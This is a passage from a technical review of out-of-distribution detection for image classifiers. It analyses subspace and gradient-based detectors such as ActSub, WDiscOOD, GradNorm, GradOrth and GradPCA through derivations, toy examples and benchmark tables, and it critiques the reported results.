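| PCA, 512 directions kept | 64.1% / 71.6% | 81.0% / 96.1% | 80.4% / 96.2% |
| PCA, with the softmax-invariant direction moved to the residual | 65.7% / 90.6% | 81.4% / 96.4% | 80.7% / 96.7% |
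| Null space of W | 66.4% / 92.2% | 81.7% / 96.4% | 80.0% / 96.8% |
| SVD of W (ActSub) | 67.5% / 92.7% | 84.9% / 93.6% | 84.2% / 97.0% |

Moving a single direction out of the principal subspace raised the similarity score's far-OOD AUROC by 19 points. That direction has high variance but no effect on the softmax, so the gain is strong evidence that the distinction between variance and influence matters in practice, but it doesn't show that weight-based subspaces are better in general. *ViM* found that the PCA residual beat NuSA, though it used a different network and measured lengths rather than the cosine similarities measured here.

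Going beyond the null space improved the similarity score's results on far-OOD data by only half a point. It improved the energy score's results on near-OOD data by about three points, but worsened them by a similar amount on far-OOD data. The combined detector lost little performance when its similarity score used the whole activation vector, with an AUROC of 84.1% on near-OOD data and 96.0% on far-OOD data. So ActSub's near-OOD gain comes mainly from applying SCALE to a cleaner input, and the ignored directions help mostly on far-OOD data.

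Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, argue that residual scores give weak near-OOD results because near-OOD inputs activate the features of their predicted class much as ID inputs do. They therefore fit a small subspace to each class and measure how unusual an input is within it. Adding this signal to ViM on ResNet-50 raised near-OOD AUROC from 72.0% to 77.4%.

### Splitting by the predicted class

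*CORE* uses only w, the row of W for the predicted class. It splits the activation vector into a part along w and a remainder perpendicular to w, then computes the cosine similarity between this remainder and the average remainder of training images from that class. It rescales this similarity and the energy score to a common spread and adds them to get the final score.

The remainder doesn't affect the predicted class's logit, but it can still change the logits of all the other classes, so it is much larger than the null space. The paper describes the remainder as what the classifier discards, which is true only for the predicted class's logit.

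Across five combinations of network and ID dataset, *CORE* reports an average AUROC of 84.9%, compared with 83.6% for Mahalanobis++ and 81.6% for ViM. The similarity score alone reached 81.3% and energy alone 80.6%, so most of the improvement comes from combining them. On ImageNet-1K, every detector in these tests had only about 13 training images per class. With all the training data, CORE outperformed Mahalanobis++ by an average of 1.6 points on the three ImageNet networks.

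### WDiscOOD: a split from class labels

*WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) splits the activation space with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses class labels but not the head. LDA finds directions in which the variance between classes is large compared with the variance within classes. In the lighting example, it selects the first activation, as the head does, even though the second has nine times the variance.

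WDiscOOD works in four steps:

1. Rescale the activation space so that the variation within classes is the same in all directions. This is called whitening.
2. Use LDA to find the discriminative subspace, and take everything perpendicular to it as the residual subspace.
3. In the discriminative subspace, measure the distance to the nearest class centre. In the residual subspace, where the classes overlap, measure the distance to the centre of all training data.
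4. Add the two distances, with a weight α on the second.

On ResNet-50, WDiscOOD's average AUROC over six OOD datasets was 87.2%, compared with 86.6% for the Mahalanobis distance and 84.9% for ViM. On ViT-B/16, the figures were 94.4%, 94.3% and 94.3%. The small gap to Mahalanobis is unsurprising. After whitening, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the nearest class centre. If the discriminative subspace contains all the differences between class centres, the square of that distance is the sum of the squares of WDiscOOD's two distances. WDiscOOD then differs mainly in the weight α it gives the residual part, which is 5 on ResNet-50 and 1 on the ViT.

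The larger gaps to logit scores on ResNet-50 are less meaningful than they appear, because Energy did no better than chance on Chen and colleagues' network. Its AUROC there was 50%, far below what Guan and colleagues reported for Energy on a standard ResNet-50.

On ResNet-50, WDiscOOD's residual distance alone had an AUROC of 86.6%, compared with 84.0% for the PCA residual. On the ViT, the figures were 93.7% and 92.4%. The residual distance did better than the discriminative distance on textures but worse on iNaturalist and the two scene datasets, the same pattern as in ActSub. WDiscOOD also works on image encoders that have no classification head, where NuSA and ActSub can't be used. Its lead there was again about half a point over the better of the two distance methods tested.

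### P-OCS: random changes outside the PCA subspace

In *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) return to PCA. Their detector, P-OCS, randomly perturbs only the part of the activation vector outside the principal subspace. The score is the distance the vector moves, and a high score means an unusual input.

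If r is the part outside the principal subspace, one step replaces it with

[(1 − ε)I + εQ]Dr,

where Q is a random orthogonal matrix, D is a random diagonal matrix and ε sets the strength. Suppose D is the identity. The distance moved is then ε‖Qr − r‖. In a space with many dimensions, Qr is almost perpendicular to r, so this is about 1.4ε‖r‖, a constant multiple of the PCA residual. A random D changes the weights of the directions but adds no information about the data. P-OCS should therefore rank images much as the plain residual does, with some added noise.

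The experiments provide little evidence in favor of P-OCS. Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0% on a set of skin images, but they compare P-OCS only with three versions of ReAct and not with the PCA residual. They present the ImageNet results only as bar charts. One table reports an AUROC of 99.8% with no perturbation steps, but the score as defined would then be zero for every image, which should give an AUROC of 50%. They also claim a convergence guarantee in the abstract but do not prove it in the paper.

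## GradNorm and GradOrth: gradients of the final layer

GradNorm and GradOrth, two of the best-known gradient detectors, use only the gradient with respect to W, the weight matrix of the head. That gradient is a product of two vectors that the forward pass has already computed, so for these detectors the backward pass adds no information beyond what the forward pass provides.

### Every row is a multiple of the activations

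Take any number s that depends on the logits l = Wz + b. The weight in row k and column j of W affects only the k-th logit, where it multiplies the activation zⱼ. By the chain rule, the derivative of s with respect to that weight is aₖzⱼ, where aₖ is the derivative of s with respect to the k-th logit. Over all the weights this gives

∂s/∂W = a zᵀ,

the outer product of a and z. It is a matrix with one row per class, and row k is the activation vector multiplied by aₖ.

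If s is the cross-entropy loss against a target t whose entries sum to one, then s = log ∑ⱼ exp(lⱼ) − ∑ⱼ tⱼlⱼ. Its derivative with respect to the k-th logit is pₖ − tₖ, so a is the softmax output minus the target.

Suppose a network with four classes and two activations gives z = (3, 1) and p = (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). Subtracting the uniform target of 0.25 from each entry of p gives a = (0.6, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2). The gradient has the row (1.8, 0.6) for the first class and (−0.6, −0.2) for each of the others. The absolute values of its entries add up to 4.8, the product of the corresponding sums for a (1.2) and z (4). This holds for any outer product, so a detector can compute the size of the gradient without backpropagation.

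The choice of s affects only the first vector. In the table, u is the uniform target and MSP is the maximum softmax probability.

| Number differentiated | a | Sum of the gradient's absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the logits | 1 for every class | C · ‖z‖₁ |
| Largest logit | 1 for the predicted class, 0 for the rest | ‖z‖₁ |
| Energy score | p | ‖z‖₁ |
| Cross-entropy against the predicted class | p minus that class's one-hot vector | 2(1 − MSP) · ‖z‖₁ |
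| Cross-entropy against the uniform target | p − u | ‖p − u‖₁ · ‖z‖₁ |

### GradNorm: confidence times activation length

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, introduced GradNorm, which uses the last row of the table:

GradNorm(x) = ‖p − u‖₁ · ‖z‖₁.

A low score means an unusual input. They derive this factorisation and treat it as the reason the method works, because it combines information from the output and the activations.

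The first factor measures how far the prediction is from uniform. If the softmax splits the probability evenly among m of C classes, this factor is 2(1 − m/C). With 1,000 classes, it is 1.998 for one class, 1.996 for two and 1.8 for a hundred. The GradNorm score therefore barely drops for an image of a husky that resembles a malamute, whereas the MSP can drop to 0.5. The second factor is the length term also used in NCI, which helps because ID activation vectors tend to be longer.

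On a ResNetV2-101 trained on ImageNet-1K, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 71.0% for the energy score. Its two factors did worse separately, at 73.2% for the output and 71.0% for the activation length. GradNorm also did better than the loss it differentiates, which is the energy score minus the mean logit. The mean logit barely changes between inputs in a typical classifier, so this comparison nearly repeats the one with energy.

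ID images have the larger gradients because the uniform target is a poor description of an image that the network recognises. When Huang and colleagues used the predicted class as the target, ID images had the smaller gradients and detection became much worse, with FPR95 48 points higher on the SUN scene photographs. They attribute the difference to the uniform target's use of all the classes. Another possible reason, based on the table, is that the two factors partly cancel when the predicted class is the target. The output factor, 2(1 − MSP), is then small for ID images, while ‖z‖₁ is large.

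### Testing whether the gradient is needed

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, tested whether detectors could do as well without gradients. Their small experiments used networks trained on one of three datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN or CIFAR-10, with the other two as OOD data. They compared two scores that use no gradient with seven gradient scores, most of which they computed both for the whole network and for the final layer alone.

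The two gradient-free scores had the highest average AUROCs. GradNorm's output factor, without the activation length, reached 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm on the final layer. The output factor of ExGrad, a gradient score that the team devised, reached 93.3%, compared with 92.6% for the best version of ExGrad. ExGrad is the average size of the gradient when the label is drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. On the final layer it equals 2‖z‖₁ · ∑ₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), where the sum is the output factor.

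Two of the other gradient scores are degenerate on the final layer. The first averages the size of the gradient over all labels with equal weight. The size for label k is 2(1 − pₖ)‖z‖₁, and the average over the C classes is 2(1 − 1/C)‖z‖₁, which does not depend on the predicted probabilities p. Activation length alone therefore gives the same AUROC, 85.0%. The second score takes the size of the average gradient, with labels weighted by p. That average is exactly zero for every image, because the weighted average of the one-hot labels is p. The reported AUROCs of 73% and 74% must come from rounding errors or from code that differs from the printed formula.

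Igoe and colleagues then multiplied four output scores by ‖z‖₁ and added the ImageNet-1K tests that Huang and colleagues used. All figures are average AUROCs.

| Output score | Small datasets, alone | Small datasets, times ‖z‖₁ | ImageNet-1K, alone | ImageNet-1K, times ‖z‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.2% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 82.1% |
| Energy | 91.0% | 89.6% | 82.7% | 87.9% |
| Distance from uniform | 93.5% | 90.6% (GradNorm) | 81.6% | 86.4% (GradNorm) |
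| Sum of squared probabilities | 93.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 74.8% |

Energy times activation length beat GradNorm on all four ImageNet-1K OOD datasets. Using a different norm for z raised the average further, to 91.7%, but the team chose that norm on the test data and acknowledges that the comparison is unfair.

Activation length improved three of the four scores on ImageNet-1K but made all four worse on the small datasets. For the distance from uniform, it raised the AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, but lowered it from 97.4% to 89.6% with MNIST as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier write that GradNorm's joint information improves on output-only scores, which is true of the results on ImageNet-1K but not of those on the small datasets.

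ExGrad's AUROC on ImageNet-1K was only 69.4%. Its output factor is small for confident predictions, so it conflicts with the activation length, as the predicted-class target does. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the sum of squared probabilities is large for confident predictions and also got worse when multiplied by ‖z‖₁. Igoe and colleagues do not explain this.

Igoe and colleagues also tested an argument made by Lee and AlRegib in 2020, that an unfamiliar image produces a large gradient because the network would have to learn new features to represent it. Igoe and colleagues object that the network can fit a single image without new features, by changing its output at one point. They therefore designed a loss that also includes one training image from each class, which a network can't fit that way. If the argument were right, gradients from the whole network should do better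 on this loss than gradients from the final layer, but their AUROC was 78.7%, compared with 92.5% for the final layer. The whole-network result varied widely between dataset pairs, with a standard deviation of 22 points, so this is evidence against the argument but doesn't refute it.

Igoe and colleagues conclude that GradNorm's strength comes only from combining activations with outputs. For the final layer, this follows from the algebra. GradNorm and GradOrth are still usually classified as gradient-based methods, as in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024).

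### GradOrth: projecting the gradient

Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, add a subspace. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a few training images per class through the network, ten for ImageNet-1K or five for CIFAR, and collect the activation vectors without subtracting the mean.
2. Use an SVD to find the fewest directions that cover 97% of the vectors' total squared length. These form the columns of U.
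3. For a new image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to W and project each row onto the subspace.
4. Take the length of the projected gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, as the score. A low score means an unusual input.

Projecting the rows turns a zᵀ into a (UUᵀz)ᵀ, so the score is

GradOrth(x) = ‖a‖ · ‖UUᵀz‖.

This is again an output factor times an activation length, but the length is now that of the part of z inside the subspace. Behpour and colleagues explain the method with a drawing of the angle between the gradient and the subspace, but GradOrth scores the length of the gradient's projection, without dividing by the gradient's length. Dividing would give the cosine of the angle, ‖a‖ · ‖UUᵀz‖ / (‖a‖ · ‖z‖), where the output factor cancels and leaves NECO's projection ratio.

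The GradOrth paper does not specify which target the loss uses at test time. The predicted class would be a poor choice, because it would make the output factor ‖a‖ small for ID images. Seleznova and colleagues wrote their own version because no official code was available, and they use the uniform target. The output factor is then √(∑ₖ pₖ² − 1/C). With 1,000 classes, it falls from 1.00 to 0.71 when a confident prediction becomes an even split between two classes, so GradOrth lowers the ambiguous husky's score far more than GradNorm does.

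### What the projection contributes

GradOrth did very well in Behpour and colleagues' experiments. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, its FPR95 averaged 18.9% over four OOD datasets, compared with 40.3% for GradNorm and 22.7% for ASH-B, an activation-shaping method. (The paper prints 18.6% for GradOrth, which is not the average of its four results.) On a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100, GradOrth's FPR95 was 33.4%, compared with 41.4% for the next best method. Computing the subspace from more training images per class made little difference. Seleznova and colleagues found GradOrth's performance much less consistent on the models they tested.

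Behpour and colleagues also tried skipping the SVD and projecting onto the whole space spanned by the sampled activations. With 10,000 ImageNet-1K images, this is probably the entire activation space, so the projection would change nothing. Average FPR95 on the ResNet-50 rose to 32.7%, and FPR95 on textures rose from 11% to 28%.

The factorisation suggests why the projection helps. In a plain gradient norm, a component outside the subspace makes z longer, which counts as evidence that the input is ordinary. GradOrth removes this component, which prevents that error but also discards evidence that the input is unusual. Image A of the toy network, a class 1 image with a strong extra activation that the head ignores, therefore gets the same GradOrth score as an ordinary class 1 image. GradOrth can detect an input only if its output is unusually uncertain or its projected activations are unusually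 short.

### Does the subspace belong to the gradients?

Behpour and colleagues justify using activations in GradOrth by pointing to the form of the training updates. The gradient for a batch of images is a sum of outer products, a₁z₁ᵀ + a₂z₂ᵀ + …, so each of its rows is a linear combination of the images' activation vectors zᵢ. Seleznova and colleagues prefer to compute the subspace from the gradients themselves. They object that Behpour and colleagues give no formal reason why the main directions of the activations should match meaningful directions in gradient space.

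The objection is partly right. If all ID activations lie in a subspace, every row of every ID gradient lies there too. A gradient with a row outside the subspace therefore can't come from an ID image, which is the same guarantee the activations provide. So the factorisation provides a formal connection, at least before the SVD discards the last 3% of the squared length.

But GradOrth's subspace is much larger than the one the ID gradients occupy, because it restricts the gradient's rows but not how they combine with the output. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes has fully collapsed, so that all images of a class have the same activations. ID images then produce only 1,000 different gradients, which span at most 1,000 dimensions. If the class means span 1,000 dimensions of activation space, the matrices whose rows lie in that span form a space with a million dimensions (1,000 × 1,000). PCA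 on the gradients would find the smaller space, but GradOrth's SVD can't because it never uses the output factor.

Seleznova and colleagues also object that GradOrth needs large batches, which limits its use on datasets with many classes. This seems minor, since ten images per class is less than 1% of the ImageNet-1K training set.

### PCA on the gradient of a logit

A detector can avoid choosing a target by differentiating the logits instead of a loss. For the sum of the logits, every entry of a is 1, so the gradient is C copies of z stacked on top of each other. The inner product of two such gradients is C times the inner product of the activations. All eigenvalues are therefore multiplied by C and all projection ratios stay the same, with or without centring. PCA on this gradient is PCA on the penultimate activations. Averaging the logits instead of summing them changes only the scale.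 (The GradPCA paper describes both this output and the largest logit as its default.)

The gradient of the largest logit is non-zero only in the predicted class's row, as in the toy network, and that row is the activation vector. Two images with different predicted classes therefore have perpendicular gradients, however similar their activations are.

Suppose the subspace is the span of the mean gradients of the classes, without centring, and the network classifies all training images correctly. The mean gradient of class c then has the class's mean activation vector m_c in row c and zeros elsewhere. Only one of these mean gradients overlaps with the gradient of a new image, the one for its predicted class, so the projection ratio is

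|z · m_c| / (‖z‖ ‖m_c‖),

the size of the cosine between the activations and the mean of the predicted class. This test can detect blends of classes that PCA on the activations accepts, including image B of the toy network. It resembles NCI, which compares the centred activations with the head's weights for the predicted class. Neither test needs a gradient, since the detector only has to store one mean or weight vector per class.

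### Two million numbers from 2,048

Seleznova and colleagues argue for gradients partly because they have many dimensions, which should make it unlikely that a gradient falls in the ID subspace by chance and hard for an attacker to put one there. The gradient of a ResNet-50's final layer has 2,048,000 entries. But p depends on the image only through z, so once the scalar is fixed, the 2,048 activations determine every entry. An attacker who reproduces the activations of an ID image also reproduces its gradient.

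The argument from chance has the same problem. A random direction in 2,048,000 dimensions has on average 0.05% of its squared length in a given 1,000-dimensional subspace, compared with 49% in 2,048 dimensions. But the gradient of the sum of the logits has the same projection ratio as the activations, so a random activation vector still gives 49%. With the largest logit, the share falls to 0.05% because the test compares z with one class mean instead of a 1,000-dimensional subspace. Making that comparison directly on the activations gives the same result.

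Final-layer gradients can still make existing information easier to use. The inner product of two gradients a zᵀ and a′z′ᵀ is (a · a′)(z · z′), so PCA on them is a form of kernel PCA on the activations. Two images are similar under this kernel only if both their activations and their output factors are similar. This kernel may be better than a generic one, but any advantage comes from how it combines the output with the activations, not from the number of entries in the gradient.

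The argument applies only to the final layer. In an earlier fully connected layer, the gradient for one image is also an outer product, but its factors are that layer's input and the error signal backpropagated from later layers. The penultimate activations don't generally determine either factor, so gradients from earlier layers can contain information that the last hidden layer has lost. Simple scores have not benefited from this information. When Huang and colleagues computed GradNorm over all parameters, FPR95 rose from 54.7% to 69.4%, and averaging GradOrth over all layers of the ResNet-50 raised its FPR95 from 18.9% to 20.4%. However, both tests combine the layers by size, so useful directions could be lost in the total.

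## Projected gradients and GradPCA: principal components of parameter gradients

PCA keeps the direction of a gradient, which a score based only on the gradient's size discards. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compresses the gradient of the whole network to a few hundred numbers and passes these to an existing detector. GradPCA, by Seleznova and colleagues, scores each gradient by its projection ratio. Both methods assume that the gradients of ID images lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and the argument for this comes from research on the neural tangent kernel.

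### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose we compute the gradient of one network output for each of N images and make these gradients the columns of a matrix F, with one row per weight. PCA requires the eigenvectors of FFᵀ, a matrix with one row and one column per weight. For the ResNet-18 that Wu and colleagues use, which has 11.17 million weights, this matrix would have about 125 trillion entries.

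The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the product in the other order, Θ = FᵀF. It has one row and one column per image, and each entry is the inner product of two images' gradients. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 it has 2.5 billion cells, which is still large but about 50,000 times smaller. Its eigenvectors give the principal components of the gradients:

1. Let v be an eigenvector of Θ with a positive eigenvalue σ, so that FᵀFv = σv.
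2. Multiply both sides by F. This gives (FFᵀ)(Fv) = σ(Fv), so Fv is an eigenvector of FFᵀ with the same eigenvalue.
3. The squared length of Fv is vᵀFᵀFv = σ, so dividing Fv by √σ gives a principal component of length one.

Each principal component is therefore a weighted sum of the images' gradients, and v contains the weights. If PCA is to measure variation around the mean, we must first subtract the mean gradient from every column of F. The rest of the argument stays the same.

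In the toy network with three activations, the gradient of the winning logit is (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for class 1 and (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0) for class 2. With two images of each class, the NTK is

| | Class 1 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class 1** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Class 1** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Class 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Class 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Its eigenvalues are 8, 8, 0 and 0. The eigenvector v = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 gives Fv = (2.83, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and dividing by √8 gives the first coordinate direction, which the class 1 gradients lie along.

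The kernel comes from the theory of how networks learn. A small training step on one image changes the output for a second image by roughly the learning rate, times the derivative of the first image's loss, times the kernel entry for the pair. A large entry means that training on one image strongly affects the output for the other. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, the kernel stays fixed during training, but in real networks it changes.

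### The evidence for NTK alignment

NTK alignment is the tendency of the kernel to take on the class structure of the task during training. In a classifier, entries for two images of the same class become large and entries for images of different classes become small, as in the table above. If all images of a class had the same gradient, the kernel of a problem with C classes would have rank at most C. This bound would hold even if the entries between different classes were large.

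Seleznova and colleagues take most of their evidence from earlier work. They cite *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin and others, 2021), which described the alignment, for its low-rank effect and its differences between layers. Alignment is usually weaker in early layers and often strongest in intermediate ones. They cite *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (2023), which shares three authors with the GradPCA paper, for the block structure. According to their summary, NTK alignment appeared in more cases than neural collapse in that work, and other researchers have found that alignment starts early in training.

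They also show heatmaps of the kernels of three trained networks, one for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, on 120 training images. The blocks for images of the same class are clearly visible. But the heatmaps include no unseen or OOD images, and a class can still vary a good deal even when its block is visible.

Wu and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between an image's gradient and the mean gradient of its class was 0.59 for CIFAR-10 training images and 0.47 for test images. On ImageNet-1K the figures were 0.51 and 0.45. Two random vectors with millions of entries would have a similarity close to zero, so the gradients of a class do share a direction. But at a cosine of 0.47, the class mean accounts for only about 22% of the gradient's squared length, so a subspace built from class means can miss much of an ordinary image's gradient.

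### Compressing the gradient of a whole network

Wu and colleagues differentiate the energy because it can be computed without a label. Apart from the sign, its gradient is the average of the gradients of all the logits, weighted by the softmax probabilities, so for a confident prediction it is nearly the gradient of the largest logit.

They then subtract the mean training gradient and divide each entry by a measure of its spread over the training data, so that weights with large gradients do not dominate. They skipped this division for two of the four CIFAR-10 networks, where the spread matrix contained many infinite values. Finally, they project the result onto K directions, which leaves K numbers per image.

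One way to choose the directions is PCA by power iteration, which avoids both large tables:

1. Start with K random directions in the space of weights and make them perpendicular to one another.
2. Multiply them by Fᵀ and then by F. This stretches each component of a direction in proportion to its eigenvalue.
3. Make the directions perpendicular again and repeat.

If one eigenvalue is ten times another, three rounds increase the ratio of its component to the other's a thousandfold, so the directions soon turn towards the leading eigenvectors. Automatic differentiation can compute both products one batch of images at a time, without storing F. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward or backward pass.

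The computation is still slow. Finding 200 components for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 14 hours on four graphics processors, and storing them takes about 9 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Using the mean gradient of each class as a direction instead took about 22 seconds. Wu and colleagues used PCA for three of the CIFAR-10 networks, and class means for the largest CIFAR-10 network and all ImageNet-1K networks.

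### Two hundred components against ten class means

They compared the two choices on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using the distance to the nearest training examples as the score. The table shows averages over SVHN, textures and two sets of scene images, along with their result for the same score on penultimate activations. The residual is the part of an ID test gradient that the projection removes, relative to the whole gradient.

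| Vector | Dimensions | Residual | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, PCA | 200 | 0.08 | 21.6% | 96.3% |
| Gradient, PCA | 10 | 0.62 | 36.1% | 94.9% |
| Gradient, class means | 10 | 0.68 | 39.1% | 94.6% |
| Penultimate activations | 512 | – | 27.6% | 95.8% |

With ten dimensions, directions from PCA and from class means perform about equally well, so the class means approximate the top ten components. But both do worse than the activations. Gradients do better only when the subspace also includes directions in which images of the same class differ from one another. This fits Wu and colleagues' observation that OOD gradients have ordinary values along roughly the first C components and unusually large values along the later ones.

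Adding components eventually stops helping. For the nearest-neighbour score, FPR95 was lowest at 230 components and slightly higher at 250. Wu and colleagues recommend using the smallest number that covers all the variance of ID gradients, because further directions would contain little ID variation and bring more of the OOD gradients into the subspace.

The residual clearly separated ID from OOD images. With 200 components, it averaged 0.08 for CIFAR-10 test images and 0.87 for OOD images from SVHN. The theory could not establish that a whole network's OOD gradients leave the ID subspace. This result is the best direct evidence that they do, but it covers only one network and one OOD dataset.

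Their detector, however, keeps only the gradient's coordinates inside the subspace and discards the residual. They thought a residual score would take too much computation for such long vectors, but if the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, Pythagoras' theorem gives the residual's length from the gradient's length and its K coordinates, with almost no extra computation. GradPCA's projection ratio contains the same information.

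*GROOD* (El Araby, Sahoo et al., 2025) also uses no spectral decomposition. It computes gradients with respect to a synthetic OOD prototype and scores an image by the nearest-neighbour distance between these gradients.

### The ImageNet results and an implausible zero

On ImageNet-1K, each gradient becomes 1,000 numbers, its inner products with the class means. Wu and colleagues train a small classifier (a normalisation layer and one linear layer) on these numbers and apply a standard logit score to its output. For a ResNet-50, this classifier reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network, so the 1,000 numbers retain nearly all the class information.

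The energy score's average FPR95 fell from 57.5% on the network's own logits to 27.9% on the logits of the new classifier. But the FPR95 was 0.00% on Places and 67.5% on SUN, another collection of scene photographs, where the ordinary energy score did better, at 58.3%. Wu and colleagues take the zero as a sign that Places differs greatly from ImageNet-1K in gradient space. An artefact in the data or the set-up seems more likely, because none of the other three networks showed anything similar. On those networks, the effect of switching to gradients ranged from a 3.8-point reduction in the energy score's average FPR95 to a 0.2-point increase.

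Much of the reported advantage on the ResNet-50 depends on that zero on Places. The best gradient-only version uses ReAct and has an average FPR95 of 23.0%, compared with 30.7% for ReAct on activations. Adding the two scores lowers the average to 19.6%. Without Places, the three-dataset averages are 30.7% for gradients and 29.8% for activations. With the plain energy score, gradients keep a clear advantage on these three datasets, at 37.2% compared with 54.8% for activations.

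The gains on CIFAR-10 are smaller but more consistent. The gradient version had the best AUROC on all four networks, beating the best of the six competing detectors by 0.02 to 1.2 points. With CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data, its AUROC on the ResNet-18 was 91.5%, compared with 91.2% for the best competitor.

### GradPCA step by step

GradPCA also uses class means, and combines them with the NTK calculation. The preparation needs labelled training images:

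1. Choose a scalar output and a set of weights. Compute the gradient for every training image and average it within each class. This gives C vectors, and the detector needs to store no others.
2. Subtract the overall mean gradient from each class mean, and put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix G.
3. Compute GᵀG, which is an NTK with one row and one column per class. For ImageNet-1K it has only a million cells.
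4. Find its eigenvectors v and eigenvalues σ. Keep the fewest eigenvalues that add up to 99% of the total, and convert each eigenvector into a principal component Gv/√σ.

For a new image, the detector computes the gradient, subtracts the overall mean and calculates the projection ratio.

In the toy network, with the winning logit as the scalar, the overall mean is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Subtracting it leaves (1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0) for class 1 and the opposite vector for class 2. The matrix GᵀG has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and its only positive eigenvalue is 4. The principal component is (0.71, 0, 0, 0, −0.71, 0). For image B, the blend of the two classes, the gradient minus the mean is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0, −1, 0). This vector has length 1.35 and its projection onto the principal component has length 0.78. The ratio of projected to full length is therefore 0.58, so the detector can flag B.

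Seleznova and colleagues criticise Wu and colleagues for using class means as directions, because the means are generally neither perpendicular to one another nor principal components. This matters little for the version with a trained classifier, whose linear layer can correct for overlapping directions. It matters more for nearest-neighbour distances, which the overlap distorts. Apart from differences in normalisation and centring, the two methods use the same subspace when they start from the same gradients.

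The two methods differ more in their scores than in their subspaces. If a gradient lies halfway between two class means, its GradPCA ratio is 1, as for a typical ID image. Wu and colleagues' classifier can detect such a gradient because it would probably not assign a high probability to any class. If a gradient has a large component outside the subspace, GradPCA detects it, but the classifier's input excludes that component.

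### What the default setting measures

GradPCA can use the gradient of any scalar with respect to any set of weights, so its results depend on which scalar and weights Seleznova and colleagues chose. They describe the scalar as the largest logit in one place, the average of the logits in another and their sum in a third. They describe the weights as those of the last hidden layer, once adding "classifier" in brackets.

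The memory figures indicate that the weights are those of the head. A ResNetV2-50 has 2,048 penultimate activations, so its head has 204,800 weights for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. A hundred gradients of that length take 78 megabytes, which is the stated figure. For ImageNet-1K the same calculation gives 7.6 gigabytes, and the paper states 7.5. In any earlier layer, the number of weights would not depend on the number of classes, so ten times as many classes would need only ten times the memory, not about a hundred times. (The CIFAR-10 figure, 7.8 megabytes, is ten times too large for the head and is probably a slip.)

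The number of principal components helps to identify which scalar was differentiated. If it were the largest logit, an image's head gradient would be non-zero only in the row of its predicted class. The mean gradients of 1,000 classes would then be nearly perpendicular and similar in length, so covering 90% of their variance would take about 900 components. Seleznova and colleagues needed 221 on one ImageNet-1K model and 132 on the other. Such small numbers are possible only if the mean gradients of related classes point in similar directions, as they do when the scalar is the sum or average of the logits. They also describe only two options in the software, summing the logits or scoring each one separately.

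The ImageNet-1K results therefore almost certainly come from the sum or average of the logits in the head, where the gradient is just the activation vector repeated once per class. The default GradPCA score is then

‖UUᵀ(z − μ)‖ / ‖z − μ‖,

where the columns of U span the differences between the class means of the penultimate activations. This is NECO's projection ratio with centring and with a subspace from class means. The good results of the default setting are evidence for this use of activations, and they don't show that gradients contain anything more. The relevant kind of alignment is also just the first property of neural collapse, the gathering of activations around their class means.

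The choice of scalar would change which images the detector can find. If the scalar were the largest logit, the detector would use the predicted class as well as the activations, but nothing else, and image B's ratio would be 0.58 instead of 1.

One CIFAR-10 result does not fit this account. The GradPCA-Vec variant computes a separate score for each logit. In the head, the gradient of each logit is the activation vector in one row and zeros elsewhere, so all ten scores should equal the score for the sum. Yet on the pretrained CIFAR-10 model, GradPCA-Vec averaged 98.1% AUROC, compared with 96.0% for the default. Either the variant used weights below the head, or the default did not sum the logits on this dataset.

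### Cheaper storage and a hidden reweighting

If the default does use the sum in the head, it stores each activation component 1,000 times for ImageNet-1K. Keeping one copy would reduce the worst-case memory from 7.5 gigabytes to about 8 megabytes. It would also remove the main computational burden of scoring, which Seleznova and colleagues attribute to the large matrix of the final layer.

Keeping fewer components reduces memory use. On the ImageNet-1K model trained from scratch, going from 432 components to 132 lowered the average AUROC from 90.2% to 87.5%. On the pretrained model, going from 568 to 400 raised it slightly, from 82.1% to 82.5%. Using only a tenth of the training images, about 130 per class, made no noticeable difference on the model trained from scratch.

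Another variant, GradPCA+DICE, sets the gradient entries of small weights to zero before running PCA. With summed logits, this has a simple interpretation. If nⱼ is the number of classes for which the weight on activation j survives, the inner product of two gradients becomes

∑ⱼ nⱼ zⱼ z′ⱼ.

The variant therefore runs PCA on activations after multiplying each one by √nⱼ, which gives more influence to activations that many classes use strongly. Removing 80% of the weights raised the average AUROC from 82.1% to 85.5% on the pretrained ImageNet-1K model, but lowered it from 90.2% to 89.4% on the other model. The best proportion to remove varied between models, and there is no clear way to choose it from ID data.

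### Gradients from earlier layers

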